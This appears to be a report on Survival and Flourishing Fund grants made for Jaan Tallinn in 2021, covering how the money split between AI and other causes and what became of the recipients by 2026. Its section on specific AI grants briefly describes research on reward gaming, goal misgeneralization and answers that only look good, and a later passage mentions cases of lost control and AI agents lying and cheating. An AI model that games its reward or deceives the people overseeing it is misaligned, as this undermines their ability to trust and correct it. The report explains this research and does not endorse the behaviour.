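| Center for Applied Rationality | Workshops on thinking more clearly | $1,207,000 | – | $1,207,000 |
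| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) | Research on cheap food for a nuclear winter | $175,000 | $979,000 | $1,154,000 |
| David Krueger's group | AI safety research at Cambridge | $1,000,000 | – | $1,000,000 |
| Andrew Critch | AI safety research at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | $898,000 | – | $898,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Research on how governments and companies should handle AI | $253,000 | $591,000 | $844,000 |

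GovAI's total includes $253,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's H1 table lists for Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart, two political scientists who were working with GovAI. The fund's full record of grants now lists this grant under GovAI.

Alpenglow is now the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank in Whitehall, London's government district. SFF listed both names for a single recipient in 2023. CLTR's *Annual Report 2021* uses the new name, but the British company register still uses the old one. The register entry, Companies House's *ALPENGLOW GROUP LIMITED*, lists Angus Mercer, a co-founder of the think tank, as a director since November 2019. Mowshowitz thought the organisation had a solid case that it was getting useful people a hearing in government, but that SFF had paid more than its fair share of the costs.

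### How much went to AI

About a third of the $18.37M went to work aimed directly at AI (the first three rows below). Tallinn ranked AI as the greatest existential risk, followed by synthetic biology and then "unknown unknowns", in an April 2021 podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century*.

| Purpose | Largest recipients | Amount | Share |
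|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research | Center on Long-Term Risk, Krueger, Critch | $4.39M | 24% |
| AI governance and strategy | GovAI, AI Impacts | $1.29M | 7% |
| Training and support for AI safety researchers | AI Safety Support, AI Safety Camp | $0.33M | 2% |
| Community infrastructure | LessWrong and Lightcone, Center for Applied Rationality | $2.99M | 16% |
| Re-granting funds | Long-Term Future Fund, EA Infrastructure Fund | $2.79M | 15% |
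| Other catastrophic risks, or several at once | Alpenglow, ALLFED | $4.54M | 25% |
| Causes outside these | New Science, Topos Institute | $2.04M | 11% |

This report groups and totals the grants listed in SFF's tables. Each grant is counted in full under one group, based on the main subject of the recipient's work, or of the project if the grant names one. A grant counts as AI only if AI is that main subject.

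Under this rule, Alpenglow doesn't count as an AI group, because EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* lists its two areas of work as AI and biological risks. The Topos Institute doesn't count either, because its subject is mathematics. Mowshowitz backed Topos because he hoped its mathematics would help with AI safety, though he noted that its researchers didn't share his and Tallinn's view of the danger. The Center on Long-Term Risk does count, because the suffering it wants to prevent would mostly involve advanced AI systems.

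The AI share rises quickly if one also counts organisations that helped AI safety less directly:

| What counts as AI | Amount | Share of $18.37M |
|---|---|---|
| Only the three AI groups | $6.0M | 33% |
| Also LessWrong, Lightcone and the Center for Applied Rationality | $8.6M | 47% |
| Also the two re-granting funds | $11.4M | 62% |
| Also Alpenglow and Topos | $13.8M | 75% |

There is a reasonable case for each addition. Lightcone planned to give people doing useful work, mostly on AI safety, an office with free food and someone to run errands. Many of them publish on LessWrong. But the forum also hosts plenty of writing on other subjects, and people who attended a rationality workshop might go on to work in any field. Estimating how much of that money helped with AI would require knowing what they did afterwards and what they would have done without the workshop.

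The re-granting funds have records of where their money went, but their grants are just as mixed. Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) lists $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy to develop a mathematical theory of AI alignment. The same round included $32,660 for workshops for science and mathematics students and up to $55,000 to test whether forecasts of a project's impact become less accurate over longer periods. Tallinn's gifts were also large for a fund of this size. The Long-Term Future Fund spent $1.4M in 2020, about $700,000 less than SFF recommended it receive from him alone the next year.

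A third is therefore a fair estimate of the money aimed at AI, but too low for the money meant to help with AI. The 75% figure is too high for both because it counts all money given to mixed organisations as AI money.

Grants to the other groups don't closely follow Tallinn's ranking of risks. None of the 44 grants was specifically for synthetic biology, his second-ranked risk, although Alpenglow and some university centres worked on it among other things. ALLFED, whose main concern was nuclear war, got $1.154M. Yet Tallinn suggested in the interview that nuclear weapons were a clear existential danger only from the mid-1930s to the mid-1940s, before anyone knew whether the planet would survive the first explosion. The recommenders' judgement and the pool of applicants probably explain the mismatch. Mowshowitz thought none of the H2 applicants who wanted to prevent nuclear war had a promising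 plan. ALLFED at least had practical ideas for keeping people alive after one.

Larger grants for biology came later. In the second half of 2023, SFF recommended that Tallinn give $1.38M to SecureBio and SecureDNA, which work on preventing engineered pandemics.

The last group is a mixture. New Science, which wanted to find better ways to organise scientific research, got $647,000 over the two rounds, and Expii, an online service for learning mathematics and science, got $347,000. The Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own laws, got $137,000 in H1 and nothing in H2. Mowshowitz had hoped that such cities would allow challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. He lost interest in funding the institute when it told him it didn't work on this, though he admired its honesty.

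The two panels also disagreed about raising money from the rich. The H1 panel recommended $291,000 for Generation Pledge, which asks heirs to promise part of their inheritance to charity. The H2 panel turned down an application with much the same aim. Mowshowitz found that plan "deeply terrible", but he believed the other members rejected it because the expected return was too low.

### What four of the AI grants paid for

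SFF lists 43 of the 44 grants as general support, which a recipient can spend on any of its work. The exception is the grant for Trager and Barnhart. A reader can usually find out what a recipient was doing at the time, but not which part of that work Tallinn's money covered.

**David Krueger's group.** Tallinn's $1M could pay for students as well as computing hardware. *David Krueger* describes a $200,000 start-up grant from February 2021, almost certainly the one from the Long-Term Future Fund. Krueger's new lab had fewer than two GPUs per member, and none were state of the art. Researchers train AI models on these processors, so the shortage limited the experiments the group could run. Supporters of the $200,000 grant also hoped that a professor with a lab would train new safety researchers every year.

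*David Krueger*, a profile from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, includes two relevant papers from 2022. One is about goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The researchers trained an agent on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, because it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

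The other paper is about reward gaming. Developers often can't measure what they want, so they train a system on a substitute. Krueger and his co-authors call the substitute safe if a higher score on it can never mean a worse result by the true measure. This condition is extremely hard to meet. They proved that if the system can adopt any behaviour, including random mixtures of behaviours, the condition holds only when one of the two measures gives every behaviour the same score.

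Tallinn's grant may have helped with this work, but there is no good evidence that it did. The first version of the misgeneralization paper appeared in May 2021, probably too early for the money to matter. Krueger had other funders. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records another $40,000 in April 2022 for the Berkeley charity's collaboration with him.

Krueger has since left Cambridge. He was a research director at the UK AI Security Institute and now teaches at the University of Montreal. He founded Evitable, a non-profit that wants to organise the public against the race to build superintelligent AI. It argues for an indefinite pause, for instance through an international agreement to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. In Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026), he said of superintelligent AI, "We just don't know how to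 build it safely."

**Ought** received $542,000 in H2 for general support while it was building Elicit, its AI research assistant. In August 2022, Ought had ten people and described itself as an applied AI lab that approached alignment through a product. It aimed to supervise a system's reasoning rather than its results. A system rewarded only for good-looking answers may learn to produce answers that merely look good, and people have a better chance of noticing this if they can check each step.

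The charity Ought (2023) announced that it had sold its intellectual property to Elicit, a new public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), and that most of its staff had moved there. Three independent board members, Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, approved the sale after an outside valuation. Elicit had raised $9M. Ought kept a stake in Elicit and expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might become active again if Elicit made enough money.

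Tallinn's gift went to Ought, a charity that now shares ownership of its main product, Elicit, with investors. The board argued that Elicit could grow faster this way and that the stake was worth more to Ought than keeping the product. Mowshowitz worried early on that such a tool would speed up routine papers more than original thinking, and this worry applies at least as much to a company that needs customers. Ought still exists, and ProPublica's *Ought Inc* gives its 2024 expenses as $2.41M, which is surprisingly high for an organisation that had planned to be nearly inactive.

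**The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)** began inside the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and became independent in 2021. SFF's tables still list the institute for an H1 grant from Tallinn's fellow funder Jed McCaleb, but they list only GovAI for the H2 grant, which went through the Centre for Effective Altruism. By 2025, GovAI could receive donations through its own charity.

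GovAI's independence turned out to be important, because Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024. If GovAI had still been part of the institute, it would have had to look for another home, though it might have found one. Tallinn had also supported the institute, giving $478,000 in H1 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which helps university groups hire people and buy things without going through the university.

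The H1 grant supported Trager's work with GovAI. He went on to lead the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and in 2025 SFF recommended that Tallinn give the initiative $311,000.

**The Center on Long-Term Risk** studies s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far. Such suffering might result from threats between powerful AI systems that act for rival people or states. If one system threatens something terrible and the other has committed never to give in, the first may carry out the threat.

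One proposed remedy is a surrogate goal. Developers would make an AI system care about something harmless, such as whether anyone destroys a worthless object, as much as it cares about the thing an enemy might threaten. The enemy could then get as much leverage by threatening the object, and nobody would suffer if bargaining failed. It is difficult to make the system care about the object in the right way and to convince the enemy that it does.

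Mowshowitz liked the group's detailed plans but was more worried about people's concern with s-risks than about s-risks themselves. He came to support the group after hearing how it planned to limit that danger. Later recommenders also supported it, and SFF listed another $1.327M from Tallinn in the first half of 2023.

### What became of the recipients by 2026

Thirteen of the 36 recipients appear again in SFF's 2026 main round. They had received about half of the 2021 money. Six are among the nine largest recipients of 2021:

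| Recipient | Tallinn, 2021 | Tallinn, 2026 | Tallinn's matching pledge, 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLTR (formerly Alpenglow) | $1,898,000 | $429,000 | $650,000 | $3,000 |
| Lightcone | $1,435,000 | $178,000 | $493,000 | $3,011,000 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $1,218,000 | $207,000 | – | $155,000 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | $1,207,000 | $5,000 | – | – |
| ALLFED | $1,154,000 | $19,000 | $92,000 | $562,000 |
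| GovAI | $844,000 | $552,000 | $274,000 | – |

Tallinn pays a matching pledge only if the organisation raises money elsewhere. Even with the pledges, all six would get less from him than in 2021, although the 2026 round was more than three times as large as the two 2021 rounds combined. ALLFED and Lightcone now depend much more on Moskovitz. Tallinn's four largest outright grants in 2026, each above $1M, went to organisations for which SFF's 2021 tables list no grants from him. One was PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI.

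The Center for Applied Rationality received the largest grant in the first half of 2021, then $5,000. It also received that year's donations for LessWrong and Lightcone, but Lightcone now has its own charity.

CLTR still works on AI and biological risks, but nuclear weapons and extreme climate change are outside its current focus. Bengio's September 2026 essay, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, linked to CLTR's analysis of cases in which people lost control of AI systems, which found that such incidents were getting worse. Tallinn helped keep CLTR going by supporting it in several rounds between 2021 and 2026, but nothing ties that analysis to the 2021 grants in particular.

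The other three large recipients of 2021 do not appear in the 2026 main round. The Long-Term Future Fund last appears in SFF's record in 2023, with $692,000. Krueger has left his Cambridge group. Critch now runs HealthcareAgents, a company that campaigns for patients to get early access to AI-assisted healthcare, and works part-time at Berkeley.

A recipient may be absent because it didn't apply, and SFF also planned three themed rounds for 2026, so its absence doesn't mean that it closed or that SFF judged it a failure. A new grant doesn't prove that the old one worked, either. The AI Objectives Institute, the one H2 grantee that Mowshowitz considered actively harmful, received further grants in 2023 and 2024, and $312,000 from Tallinn in 2026. Later recommenders evidently disagreed with Mowshowitz, but he may still have been right about 2021.
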